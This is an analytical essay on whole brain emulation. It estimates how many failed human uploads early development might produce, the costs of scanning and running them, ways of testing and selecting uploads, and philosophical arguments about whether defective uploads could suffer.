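Some broken models might produce only noise or something like a seizure, and these could be more like failed embryos. If 60 out of 63 failures never produced coherent activity, the project would look like cloning followed by three failed transplants. Nobody knows what share of failures would be like this. Animal emulations offer only a little guidance, since the fly models mostly kept working with parts missing.

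Both analogies fail because engineers can reuse a scan. Barnard could not return Washkansky to the morning of the operation and try a different drug. Cloning teams could make another embryo from the same donor's cells, but they could not retry with an embryo that had died. The makers of an upload could correct the model, rebuild it from the stored scan, and start the same person's mind from the same moment. Someone whose first 500 models failed might still wake up in the 501st, with no knowledge of the others.

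Reusing old scans could greatly reduce the number of people scanned in vain. If the only fault was in the learning rules, developers could repair the rules and run every earlier volunteer's scan again, which might turn twenty failed attempts into successes. Heart transplant patients who died before ciclosporin became available could not be saved this way.

Reusing a scan could also greatly increase the number of failed minds. Developers can make thousands of faulty models from one scan and run each model many times, whereas a volunteer can have only one heart transplant at a time. Developers would probably be more willing to risk another failure if it did not require another volunteer.

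The worst case is a scan that can never work because it lacks something essential. Suppose one scan in five contains everything an upload needs, and each model built from a good scan has a 2% chance of working. The engineers cannot tell good scans from bad ones, so they give up on a scan only after 200 failed models. On average, they would build more than 800 failed models before one worked, nearly all of them from scans of about four people that could never have worked.

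### What attempts would cost

Money and time would limit some of these counts much more than others. The rough estimates in the table come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* and assume that advanced AI already handles the planning and analysis.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons behave and change, perhaps only once | 3 to 12 months | About $100 million for a million measurements, $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million |
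| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | No figure |
| Scanning one human brain | 2 to 4 months with a very large amount of equipment | About $4 billion for a slower, one-year scan by expansion microscopy; about $100 billion by electron microscopy |
| Running one emulation for an hour | One hour, containing up to about 5 subjective hours | $20,000 to $80,000 |

Other estimates for scanning vary just as widely. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Davidad calculated that a ten-year scan by expansion microscopy would need about 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion. X-rays from particle accelerators might cut the cost of imaging equipment to $3 billion, but this would work only if the shape of the cells and synapses revealed enough about their chemistry.

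Most of this money would go on equipment that could scan more than one brain, so 20 scans would not cost 20 times as much as one. But at 2 to 4 months each, 20 scans in a row would take three to seven years, and the 64 expected in the pessimistic six-stage example would take 11 to 21 years. Developers could scan several brains at once, but they would need more microscopes and would lose the chance to learn from each result before starting the next scan.

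A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* described a similar trade-off for the whole project. Rushing saves on salaries and running costs, but the team will probably have to redo a lot of the work. Going slowly avoids some of that rework but means paying those costs for more years. The participant added that nobody can calculate the right balance at the start because it is so unclear how hard the problem is.

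Rerunning a model is far cheaper than scanning another brain. The $4 billion that a one-year scan would cost could pay for 50,000 to 200,000 hours of running the model. The fastest scan would take two months, and in that time one set of processors could complete more than 1,400 one-hour runs at natural speed. A developer with a limited budget might therefore scan very few people and still start thousands of runs.

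At these prices, however, one subjective year would cost between $35 million and $700 million, depending on the hardware and the emulation's speed. The 19 failures in the imaginary project above, each lasting a subjective year, would cost at least $670 million. A million subjective years of trial and error, less than Emma needed, would cost at least $35 trillion, so the first developers could not afford anything like her history. They would have a strong reason to keep runs short. Short runs would limit how much time failed minds lived through, but would also leave slow faults undiscovered.

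Some of these limits would last longer than others. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, a subjective year would cost between $350,000 and $7 million, and many more organisations could afford long runs of faulty models. Cheaper computing would help much less with scanning, because chemically preparing each brain would still take several weeks.

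## How testing and selection could cut the number of failures

Developers could prevent many failures by testing their method on cells, tissue and animals before they build a human emulation. They could also choose suitable volunteers, use only the best scans, and copy only the emulations that turn out well. Screening finished emulations prevents the least harm, because developers have to run a defective upload before they can reject it.

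Suppose a method contains ten faults, each of which would ruin any human upload, and each failed upload reveals one of them. Developers who began with human uploads would have ten failures. If tests on cells revealed five of the faults and animal emulations revealed three more, only two human uploads would fail. Those two faults would probably be ones that cells and animals cannot reveal, such as errors affecting language or memories of one's own life.

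### Cells, tissue and single regions

The cheapest tests use artificial neural networks instead of living tissue. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a plan to delete information from these networks, much as a brain scan might lose it, and then try to restore what the networks could do. Engineers would know every connection in the original network, so they could measure exactly how well the repair worked. But artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones, so a repair method that works on them might not work on a brain.

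Living cells are a harder test. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to read their molecular state. Modellers could work out the learning rules from one batch and check them on another. Each batch needs one to three months to mature, and the two together would take three to six months. The main weakness is that neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain.

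At the 2023 workshop, Davidad proposed checking models against slices of human brain and against organoids, which are small clumps of neural tissue grown from human cells. Linssen and Koene list measurements that could be used for this comparison, including how often neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between spikes are, how closely the activity of different neurons is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus.

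The same measurements can expose faults in the software. If the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons may fire in unison when they should not, an error that gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Modellers can therefore rerun the network with shorter steps or more precise numbers. If its behaviour changes, the original settings were too coarse.

Modellers can also test one brain region at a time. Linssen and Koene cite a study that used visual acuity tests to compare a detailed model of the visual cortex with a simplified one. This works for vision because researchers know what the region should do and can supply its input. Testing a region involved in planning or mood would be much harder.

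Tests on cells are best at finding the shared errors that could do the most damage. If a model has the wrong value for one type of neuron, testing a few hundred cells of that type may be enough to reveal the error. But a slice of cortex has lost its connections to the rest of the brain, so tests on it cannot show whether the whole brain would sleep, wake and learn normally.

### Worms, flies and mice

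Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would record the activity of individual worms, zebrafish and flies, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals. With this data, they could find out which biological details an emulation needs before anyone pays to emulate a mammal. Very few such datasets exist.

A group at the 2023 workshop wanted to start by uploading the simplest set of neurons that can hold a memory, then check that the copy had kept the memory. The group estimated the cost at $550,000 to $1 million. Its plan came second in the participants' vote and received a $2,000 grant.

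Memory is worth testing because nobody has yet shown that a model retains what the original animal learned. A simple experiment might use ten mice, five trained to turn left in a maze and five to turn right. Researchers would scan and emulate all ten, then put each emulation in a virtual copy of the maze. Emulations that had lost the memory would choose correctly about half the time, so all ten would be right by luck in only about one in 1,000 experiments. If all ten chose correctly, that would be strong evidence that the preservation, the scan and the model had all worked, though a failure would not show which of them had gone wrong.

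The LessWrong essay recommends emulating at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before scanning a person. Developers might discover that they had missed an important molecule, blurred one region, or distorted the tissue when they expanded it. They could then correct the method and try again with another mouse. The essay predicts at least one or two such corrections, each taking weeks or months.

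Mouse emulations are also the best place to look for slow faults. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if the cost of computing is proportional to the number of neurons, a subjective year of emulation would cost roughly $30,000 to $600,000 for a mouse and $35 million to $700 million for a human. Mice live for only about two years, so developers could watch emulated ones for a whole natural lifespan. If the emulations kept eating, sleeping and learning normally throughout, this would be good evidence that the learning rules were stable, at least in mice.

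Animals cannot report confusion or lost memories, so researchers would have to train an animal before the scan, as in the maze experiment. They would then detect only the loss of memories they had deliberately created. They also could not use animals to test the parts of a model that deal with speech.

### Recordings from the same brain

Destructive scanning leaves nothing to compare the emulation with, so developers need to record the living brain beforehand. Zanichelli and colleagues describe using these recordings both to set the model's functional parameters and to check the result. Each use needs separate recordings, because a model tuned to fit a recording will match it even if many of the model's parameters are wrong.

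Researchers could record an animal's brain activity for an hour, fit their model to the first 40 minutes, and test whether it predicts the last 20. A harder test would be to switch off the same group of neurons in the brain and the model and compare the effects.

Recordings from a human brain would leave most of it unchecked. The best electrical probes can record several thousand neurons at once. Even 5,000 would be only one in every 17 million of a person's neurons, all of them close to the probes. A serious fault elsewhere might not affect the recorded neurons.

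Electrodes on the scalp can record activity across the brain, but each one averages the signals of huge numbers of cells. Developers could calculate what these electrodes would record from the emulation and compare it with the volunteer's recordings during sleep, rest and conversation. A large mismatch would be a clear warning, but a good match would be weaker evidence because many different models could produce the same averages. The LessWrong essay raises this objection to inferring learning rules from coarse measurements, and the objection applies equally to checking those rules.

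### Short first runs

The first run of a human emulation need only last a second. Operators would look for silence, runaway firing or something like a seizure, then stop the model, correct it, and start again from the same saved state. If all went well, they could make each run ten times longer than the last. After seven increases, a run would last almost four months. Many of the worst failures would probably appear in the first few runs and last only seconds.

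Saved states would also help operators find out when a fault began. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of emulated workers, that emulations could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or 288 times a day. If an upload was well in the morning and confused by the evening, operators could examine a copy from midday, then one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. About nine checks would narrow the start of the problem to a five-minute interval.

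Some faults might be visible in the saved data before they affected behaviour. A program that averaged billions of synapses could detect a drift of 0.1% a day almost immediately. But operators would also have to know that the drift was abnormal. Synapses in a healthy brain change too, and no current method can track those changes at high resolution throughout a living brain.

Other faults would show up only in long runs. The LessWrong essay compares slightly wrong learning rules to long-term use of a drug. The upload would be recognisably the same person but would learn and handle emotions differently, and its personality would gradually change. Antidepressants and sedatives can alter emotion or memory while leaving a person able to hold a normal conversation, so testers could easily miss a similar fault in an upload if they relied on a brief interview.

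Even on computers that ran an emulation at five times natural speed, the most the essay expects, a subjective year would take more than ten weeks. A company with impatient investors might stop testing much sooner. If emulations can feel, each run is also an experiment on a person, which is a moral reason to keep the runs short.

### A battery of tests

Once an upload can follow instructions, psychologists can measure its fidelity by giving it a battery of tests like the one Linssen and Koene propose and comparing its profile of scores with the original person's. The table lists some of the proposed tests.

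| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter shown two or three steps earlier |
| Visual memory | Remember an abstract figure after a delay |
| Flexible thinking | Work out a rule for sorting cards, then notice when the rule changes |
| Attention | Name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green |
| Planning | Solve a puzzle that requires several moves in the right order |
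| Movement | Put pegs in a board, type, or play an instrument |
| Personal memory | Recall specific events from the original's life |
| Professional skill | Pass an aptitude test in the original's own field |

A person's scores vary from day to day, so the volunteer should take the tests at least twice before the scan. A difference between the person and the upload matters only if it is larger than the usual difference between the person's own attempts. The upload might also remember the tests. This would spoil the card-sorting task, which depends on an unexpected change of rule, so testers would need several versions. Unlike ordinary psychologists, though, they could restart an upload from a saved state and repeat a test without the upload remembering the previous attempt.

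Averaging the results into a single fidelity score can hide a severe defect. Suppose two uploads each take ten tests. One differs from the original by 5% on every test. The other matches the original exactly on nine but scores 50% lower on the tenth, which measures whether it can form new memories. Both differ from the original by 5% on average, but the first may be almost normal, while the second has a severe disability.

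Scoring each upload by its worst result would avoid this problem, but it would treat a poor sense of rhythm as seriously as a loss of language. Weighting the tests requires a judgement about what matters in a life, and a violinist and an accountant could reasonably disagree. Several tests may also measure the same ability, so a simple average would count that ability more than once.

Researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or a pass mark. Linssen and Koene point out that tests based on neuron firing are also hard to interpret, because researchers cannot yet translate most of that activity into thoughts or feelings. Even established tests can give misleading results when psychologists use them on people from a different culture than the one used to set the normal scores.

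Such a battery would be much better at finding lost abilities than hidden distress. Tests of mood rely mostly on what people say about themselves, and Linssen and Koene note that people sometimes try to appear better or worse than they are. An upload that expected its operators to delete it if it seemed unwell would have a reason to hide its distress. Well-designed questionnaires can catch some inconsistent answers, but not distress that the upload can't report.

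### Why many defective uploads could pass a good test

Suppose developers have made 1,000 emulations, of which 900 are defective. They have a test that catches 95% of the defective ones and passes 90% of the sound ones. The test catches 855 defective emulations and misses 45. It passes 90 of the 100 sound ones and wrongly rejects 10. Of the 135 that pass, 45 are defective, or one in three.

The test is quite accurate, but nine in ten of the emulations it is used on are defective. The table shows how the result changes if the method gets better or worse while the test stays the same.

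| Defective emulations out of 1,000 | Defective ones that pass | Sound ones that pass | Share of those passing that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 450 | 5% |
| 900 | 45 | 90 | 33% |
| 990 | about 50 | 9 | 85% |

The same test is therefore least reliable early on, when few emulations work and developers need it most. Improving the method makes every later test result more trustworthy.

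A second test might help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it were just as accurate, only about 2 of the 45 remaining defective uploads would pass it, along with 81 of the 90 sound ones, and the share of defective uploads would fall from 33% to under 3%. But the 45 might have passed the first test because they all had a fault that neither test measures, such as distress that they cannot report. In that case all 45 would also pass the second test, which would reject nine more sound uploads.

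How well real tests would work depends partly on whether emulations tend to fail completely or slightly. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that the quality of emulations would rise very sharply once the technology passed a threshold. Hanson agreed. If they are right, most failed models would produce nothing like a mind, and almost any test would catch them. The wiki's author wonders whether crude versions would come first, as they do with most inventions. Simulated flies with a fifth of their neurons missing still found most of the food, which favours gradual decline over a sharp threshold, at least for scattered damage. An emulated person with a comparable loss might pass many tests.

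### What a clean record proves

If a team tests n emulations, the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Seeing no failures in n trials therefore makes a failure rate much above 3/n unlikely, but it does not rule out lower rates.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
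|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Developers could easily misuse this rule by counting repeated runs of the same emulation as separate trials. Suppose they scan 20 volunteers, build one emulation of each, and run every emulation 50 times without a problem. Counting all 1,000 runs as trials would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But the team has tried the method on only 20 brains, so the upper limit on the failure rate for a new customer's brain is about 15%.

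Copies of one scan share its gaps, its tracing errors and the original person's personality. If they also run deterministically on identical inputs, 1,000 runs will reveal no more than a single run would. Giving each copy a different task is more useful because it shows how that upload copes with many situations, but it doesn't increase the number of people on whom the team has tried the method.

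The length of the trials matters as much as their number. Even if 300 uploads all stayed well for a month, a fault in the learning rules could make them all break down in the second year. To show that fewer than about 1% fail within a subjective year, the team would need 300 volunteers and would have to run each upload for the full year. At current estimates, the computing alone would cost more than $10 billion. The first developers would almost certainly release uploads on much weaker evidence.

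### Choosing volunteers

Developers could make some failures less likely, and others easier to recognise, by choosing whom to scan. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes criteria for the first person to upload. Candidates would have to be between 21 and 65, with the upper limit set at the age when American airline pilots must retire. The criteria would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, stroke or dementia, and anyone with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They would also exclude people convicted of violent crimes, as well as members of the research team and their close relatives.

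The selection would have three stages. Applicants would first describe their health and write a short essay about why they wanted to be uploaded. Those who remained would take personality and intelligence tests, which the researchers would make rather long and tedious to put off anyone who was not serious. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This would let the team see how the candidates behaved from day to day and give the candidates time to change their minds.

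Feygin and colleagues assume that the upload will be an exact copy, so they mainly want to avoid copying a dangerous or unhappy person. Their criteria cannot prevent errors in the scan or the model, but choosing healthy volunteers would make such errors easier to notice. If an upload suddenly became depressed, for example, the developers could not blame the volunteer's medical history.

Two other suggestions in the paper would help with testing, although the paper makes them for other reasons. One is to choose people who are aware of their feelings and can describe them well, which would make developers more likely to learn of any distress. The other is to upload several people from different backgrounds at about the same time, so that they would have company. If they all developed the same unusual symptom, the developers would know to look for a shared fault.

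The healthiest volunteers also have the most to lose. Feygin and colleagues want donors to receive support for the rest of their lives, which makes sense only if they survive the scan. Dying volunteers would risk less under destructive scanning, but illness or strong medication might have affected their brains. A reasonable compromise might be a volunteer with a fatal disease that had not affected the brain. Early volunteers may also be unusually willing to take risks, and therefore not typical of later customers.

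### Choosing scans

Developers could also scan several brains and build emulations only from the best results. Before scanning, they could examine the preserved tissue for damage. Afterwards, they could have two programs trace the same neurons independently and compare the tracings, or check whether any region had unusually few synapses.

A reliable check for bad scans could prevent hundreds of failed models. In the earlier case, only one scan in five is usable and each model from a good scan has a 2% chance of working. Developers who could not recognise bad scans would build more than 800 failed models on average. If they could discard bad scans at once, the average would fall to 49.

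The people whose scans were bad would still have lost their brains. A project could reduce this harm by practising on brains donated to science, and by scanning volunteers only once the method regularly produced good scans. It would also need to know what makes a scan good. If the developers did not realise that a certain molecule mattered, even the sharpest scan might not record it.

### Copying only the best

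In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a mature economy in which companies can copy a trained worker as easily as any other software, so they would copy only the best. He expects the first scans to be destructive and to involve people at the peak of their careers. Eventually, most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that Hanson expects only a few hundred to a thousand human brains to supply the whole emulated population. Four years earlier, in the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson predicted that firms would look for the smartest, most conscientious and best-adapted workers.

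This kind of selection could make defective uploads a small share of the population. If 999 out of 1,000 scans produced unstable minds, a company could still fill every job with copies of the one that worked. Hanson suggests that emulations would watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs to see how their own lives were likely to turn out. If the oldest copies began to break down after 80 subjective years, the younger ones would have plenty of warning.

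But Hanson describes a world where emulation already works. The book assumes that emulations are cheap to make, and in the 2012 talk he chose to discuss the period after the transition, once things had settled down. In 1994 he had expected most imperfect early emulations to go crazy or attempt suicide. His later work describes how an economy could spread a successful upload, but it can't be used to estimate how many would fail before the first success.

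Copying also multiplies any fault the tests missed. In the screening example, one in three of the emulations that passed was defective. If a company picked one of them at random and made a million copies, there would be a one in three chance that all million were defective. A slow fault might then cause most of a profession to break down at about the same time.

Repeatedly restarting an upload from a saved state could hide such a fault for years. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* describes how a company might let an emulated surgeon sleep and save the rested mind. The company could then run a copy until it tired, delete it, and start another from the same saved state. An upload that always broke down after a week could work this way indefinitely, because no copy would run for more than a day. The company would see a reliable worker and have no reason to look for the fault.

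Some faults might affect every upload, leaving no good one to copy. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, argues that human minds evolved for a very different environment and would not stay sane inside a computer. In the 2012 talk, Hanson answered a similar worry by saying that people had already adapted to farms, factories and offices, and would probably adapt again. His answer is fair for many changes in daily life, but people kept their bodies through those earlier changes, so they are weaker evidence that a mind could adapt to losing its body altogether.

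### Good workers and good lives

Companies would probably select for useful work, and an upload can work well while feeling terrible. Writing on Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan imagined an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, threatens them with death if they do not excel, and sees what they can accomplish. The employer would then know how much to demand from the other copies. This would test ability very well, but it would be a very poor way to find out whether the worker had a good life.

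Caplan also asked, on Econlib (2016), why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Choosing such people could make testing less reliable, because silence from an upload that rarely complains is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Mainly for safety, Feygin and colleagues prefer passive volunteers who avoid conflict, and choosing them might have the same effect.

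Selection for output would still remove some kinds of suffering. Severe depression makes it hard to concentrate, and an upload in constant panic would probably do poor work. Hanson expects successful emulations to be less neurotic than people today, and to live without hunger, disease or physical pain. He also argues that emulated workers would earn so little that enslaving them would add hardly any profit. These are good reasons to doubt that an economy of emulations would consist mostly of miserable people. But selection for output would not remove distress that leaves performance intact or improves it, such as a constant fear of failure. To select against that, companies would have to measure wellbeing separately and be willing to reject some of their most productive workers.

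### When selection creates more failures

Choosing among existing emulations is very different from altering one to try to improve it. A developer might copy an upload 100 times, make a different random change to each copy, test them all, and keep the best. Repeating this would be a form of artificial evolution. It could repair a fault that nobody understood, or make a healthy upload more intelligent.

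A working brain has been adjusted over a long time, so a random change is much more likely to damage it than to improve it. Suppose one change in 100 helps. Ten successive improvements would then require about 1,000 altered copies, of which around 990 would be no better than before or worse. If each copy needed a subjective week of testing, the search would involve about 19 subjective years of experience, much of it in damaged minds. The final upload might be excellent, and its makers could truthfully say they had selected it carefully without mentioning the failed copies.

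The search would also preserve any harmful change that the tests did not measure. If developers selected only for intelligence, they would keep a change that made the upload more intelligent but also slightly more anxious. After ten rounds of such changes, the anxiety might be severe.

Developers could avoid some of these failures by making fewer, better-informed changes. Hanson assumes that people will not understand emulated brains well enough to redesign them, and that only a limited set of useful adjustments will be available. A team could also use cell models or mouse emulations to search for improvements before altering a human emulation. That would spare many human copies, but would find only changes that work in both mice and humans.

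## Whether a failed upload could suffer

A developer who deletes a thousand faulty uploads has done them no harm if they felt nothing. But there is a simple argument that some would feel something. A faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Consciousness does not require perfect fidelity, since people with damaged brains are conscious. So some defective uploads would be conscious, and some of their defects would make their experience bad.

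Philosophers mainly dispute whether even a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious. Medicine has good evidence about how brain damage affects experience, but all of it comes from living brains, so it applies to uploads only if software can feel.

### Whether a perfect copy would be conscious

Chalmers bases his case on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain piece by piece. He thinks experience could not fade unnoticed during this process. He also doubts that it could vanish suddenly when they replaced one particular part, because they could replace that part in ten smaller steps. Experience would then either fade over those steps or go from full to absent when they replaced one tiny component. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, so he concludes that experience would continue.

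Chalmers thinks consciousness depends only on how a system's parts are organised, so a simulated brain could have it. A common objection is that a simulated brain needn't be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He replies that a simulation does reproduce properties that depend only on organisation, which is why a simulated computer really is a computer. It is hard to see how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

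Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. They add that a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about being conscious. This supports the view that uploads would be conscious, because an upload would talk about its experience for much the same reasons as the original person.

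Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is more doubtful. He compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious:

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Could software qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | The person has a thought about the state | Yes |
| Global workspace | Many processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use the information | Yes |
| Biological | The state arises in the right neural hardware, perhaps through the exchange of electrical and chemical signals | Probably not |

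The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory partly with a memory experiment. People briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. But if a cue indicates one row just after the letters disappear, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they experienced all twelve, so experience must be more than information that a person can report. Other researchers interpret the result differently.

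Mandelbaum also points out that drugs can make people sleepy, excited or delirious without changing the brain's wiring. He concludes that functionalists may have to look below the level of neurons, at the brain's chemistry. He claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility, not that it is true.

The argument from drugs is a strong objection to emulations built from a connectome alone, but a much weaker one to models that include neuromodulators and their effects. Only the biological theory would imply that every upload feels nothing, because a computer can calculate serotonin's effects without containing any. Someone who gives that theory a 50% chance should halve their estimate of the harm to failed uploads, which could still leave a great deal.

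### How much of a brain has to work

Chalmers's argument covers only perfect copies. The best evidence about imperfect ones comes from patients. People with delirium, which often follows surgery or a serious infection, may not know where they are, be unable to follow a conversation, and see things that are not there, but they are still conscious. The psychiatrist William Breitbart and his colleagues questioned 101 cancer patients whose delirium had cleared. About half remembered it, and those who did rated their distress at 3.2 out of 4 on average. Patients who had been quiet and sluggish were just as distressed as those who had been agitated.

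The number of working neurons is a poor guide to whether a brain is conscious. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The few people born without one have trouble with balance and speech but are clearly conscious. But a small injury to the upper brainstem can put someone in a coma. An upload without a cerebellum might therefore still be able to feel, even though it would lack about four fifths of its neurons. If the faults were in the upper brainstem, losing even 1% of its neurons might leave it unable to feel anything.

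It is unclear how much of a brain must work for it to suffer. Some children are born with almost no cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker observed that such children smile, laugh and fuss in response to what happens around them, and he argued that deeper parts of the brain can support a basic form of consciousness. Critics suspect that these reactions are reflexes. If Merker is right, an emulation with a ruined cortex could still be in distress, even though it would fail every test of memory and reasoning.

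Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are slightly conscious. They doubt these literal readings and think any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation. A badly damaged emulation of a human brain would still perform a huge amount of computation. It is harder to say whether a fly model with one adjustable value performs enough.

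Comparisons with patients have an important weakness, because an upload's errors could affect every part of its brain. General anaesthetics change signalling throughout the brain and make people unconscious, while leaving nearly all the brain's connections in place. An error shared by every synapse of one type might also make an upload unconscious, in which case it would feel nothing. But other drugs that act across much of the brain, such as LSD, leave people conscious and sometimes terrified.

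### Defects that would make experience bad

Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, complains that philosophers have written thousands of pages about the experience of colour but almost nothing about suffering, and that no general theory of it exists. He distinguishes the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Some patients with brain damage report that they feel pain but do not mind it. Conversely, a stroke that damages the thalamus can cause constant burning pain in an uninjured limb.

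Errors in an upload could remove suffering as well as cause it. They could also change an upload's sensitivity to pain while improving its performance. Scientists engineered "Doogie" mice to produce more of one part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned faster than normal, but researchers later found that they also reacted more strongly to lasting pain. Developers who accidentally made a similar change in an upload might take its good test scores as a sign of success.

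Experiments on mice can show which changes make an animal react more strongly to pain, but not whether a computer model feels anything. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the Doogie mouse to argue that Eon's virtual fly has turned digital suffering into a matter of measurement.

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) proposes four conditions that any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to escape, and those states must seem directly real to it, so that it cannot recognize them as representations. Metzinger does not claim that meeting all four conditions guarantees suffering.

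A faithful emulation of a person would meet all four of Metzinger's conditions for suffering if it was conscious. On this account, a model that never formed a coherent sense of self could not suffer, however violent its activity. Metzinger also connects suffering with an unexpected loss of control, such as when someone with insomnia cannot stop intrusive thoughts. An upload might lose control far more completely if it woke without a heartbeat, could not steer its own attention, and found that its memories made no sense.

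### Why near-success may be the worst outcome

A failed emulation that does nothing harms nobody, but one that is almost right may be a person in distress, able to notice that something is badly wrong.

In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Metzinger imagined scientists asking for money to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study how such children develop. He argued that no ethics committee should approve the project, and that the first conscious machines could be very much like those infants. They would have many deficits and feel them, but have nobody to represent them on the committee.

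The invented numbers below show how expected distress could rise and then fall as a method improves. Distress is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| State of the model | Chance that it is conscious | Average distress if conscious | Expected distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0% | none | 0 |
| Something like a seizure | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Awake but confused and unable to speak | 60% | 7 | 4.2 |
| Almost faithful, with mild faults | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
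| Faithful | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On these numbers, developers who improved a method that produced only seizures could make matters much worse before making them better. Sandberg similarly says, in an article reposted by MacSurfer, that activity resembling an epileptic seizure would probably mean that an emulation was not conscious, but also that its makers were getting closer to something worrying.

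Developers would also treat these failures differently. They would probably stop a silent model within seconds. If a model opened its eyes and seemed to track a moving object, it would be their most exciting result yet, so they would run it for longer and start more copies to study it.

An upload very close to the original might be better off than the table suggests, because it could ask for help and its makers might know what to repair. A model that can feel much more than it can express is probably in the greatest danger.

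### Signs of pain in a mind that cannot speak

Behaviour alone may not show whether a failed upload is suffering. Biologists suspect that an animal is in pain if it guards an injured limb, learns to avoid whatever hurt it, or seeks out painkillers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that existing learning programs could do all this if a programmer gave them a virtual body with damage sensors and penalised them whenever the sensors fired. They think this is some reason to take such programs' welfare seriously, though a program might behave this way without feeling pain.

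An upload in pain might also show no such behaviour. In a 2024 study led by Yelena Bodien, researchers tested 241 patients who could not visibly respond to commands. Brain recordings showed that 60 of them repeatedly imagined movements, such as playing tennis, when asked to. Other researchers had earlier used this method to ask yes-or-no questions of a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state. Operators could likewise ask a silent upload to imagine playing tennis if it was in pain. They could read its activity in far more detail than any hospital scanner allows, but the upload would have to understand the question.

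If an upload had lost language, operators could test whether it was suffering by restarting the same saved state twice and giving one copy a simulated painkiller. If that copy became calmer and its brain activity looked less like that of a person in pain, the other copy was probably suffering, assuming uploads can suffer at all. But the drug might only have sedated the copy, and if the model's opioid receptors were faulty, it might have no effect even on severe pain.

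None of these tests can prove that an upload feels nothing, since one fault could cause both its pain and its failure to respond.

### Sandberg's rule for emulated animals

Most early failures would be emulations of animals, which could not describe their experience even if they worked perfectly. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. An experiment too cruel to perform on a mouse would then also be too cruel for an emulated one.

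The rule is useful because existing ethics committees could apply it now, without knowing which theory of consciousness is correct. If the biological theory is true, following the rule would sometimes slow research to protect software that felt nothing. If the theory is false, ignoring the rule might permit a great deal of torture.

One difficulty is deciding when the rule begins to apply. Most models will fall somewhere between a drawing of a mouse brain, which has no feelings, and a complete emulation, which might have all of a mouse's feelings. If the rule covered all of these models, thousands of ordinary neuroscience simulations would need ethical review. It might be sensible to apply the rule only to models that cover most of the brain and behave like the animal in some respects, but that would leave out a damaged model that could feel without being able to act.

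The rule may also protect defective emulations too little. A healthy mouse in a comfortable cage is not in constant pain, but a faulty emulation of it could be, even in a virtual copy of that cage. Committees would need to consider what the particular emulation might be feeling, as well as what a mouse would feel in its place.

Sandberg suggests that scientists who know enough to create a digital brain that can suffer should also know enough to bypass its pain centres. This could work for injuries and surgery. It is a less convincing answer to suffering caused by mistakes, since developers can copy a brain without understanding it, and blocking pain would not prevent panic or despair. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether an artificial system could keep pain's useful function of guiding behaviour without suffering. Even if engineers could design such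 a system, applying the design to an upload would make the upload less like the original person.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 Metzinger called for a much stronger rule: a worldwide ban, until 2050, on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Governments could lift the ban earlier or extend it as scientists learned more.

He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons. Evolution has already filled the world with suffering animals, and artificial minds could one day greatly outnumber people. Without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, he says, nobody can calculate the risk of another such increase, and running an incalculable risk of that size is unethical.

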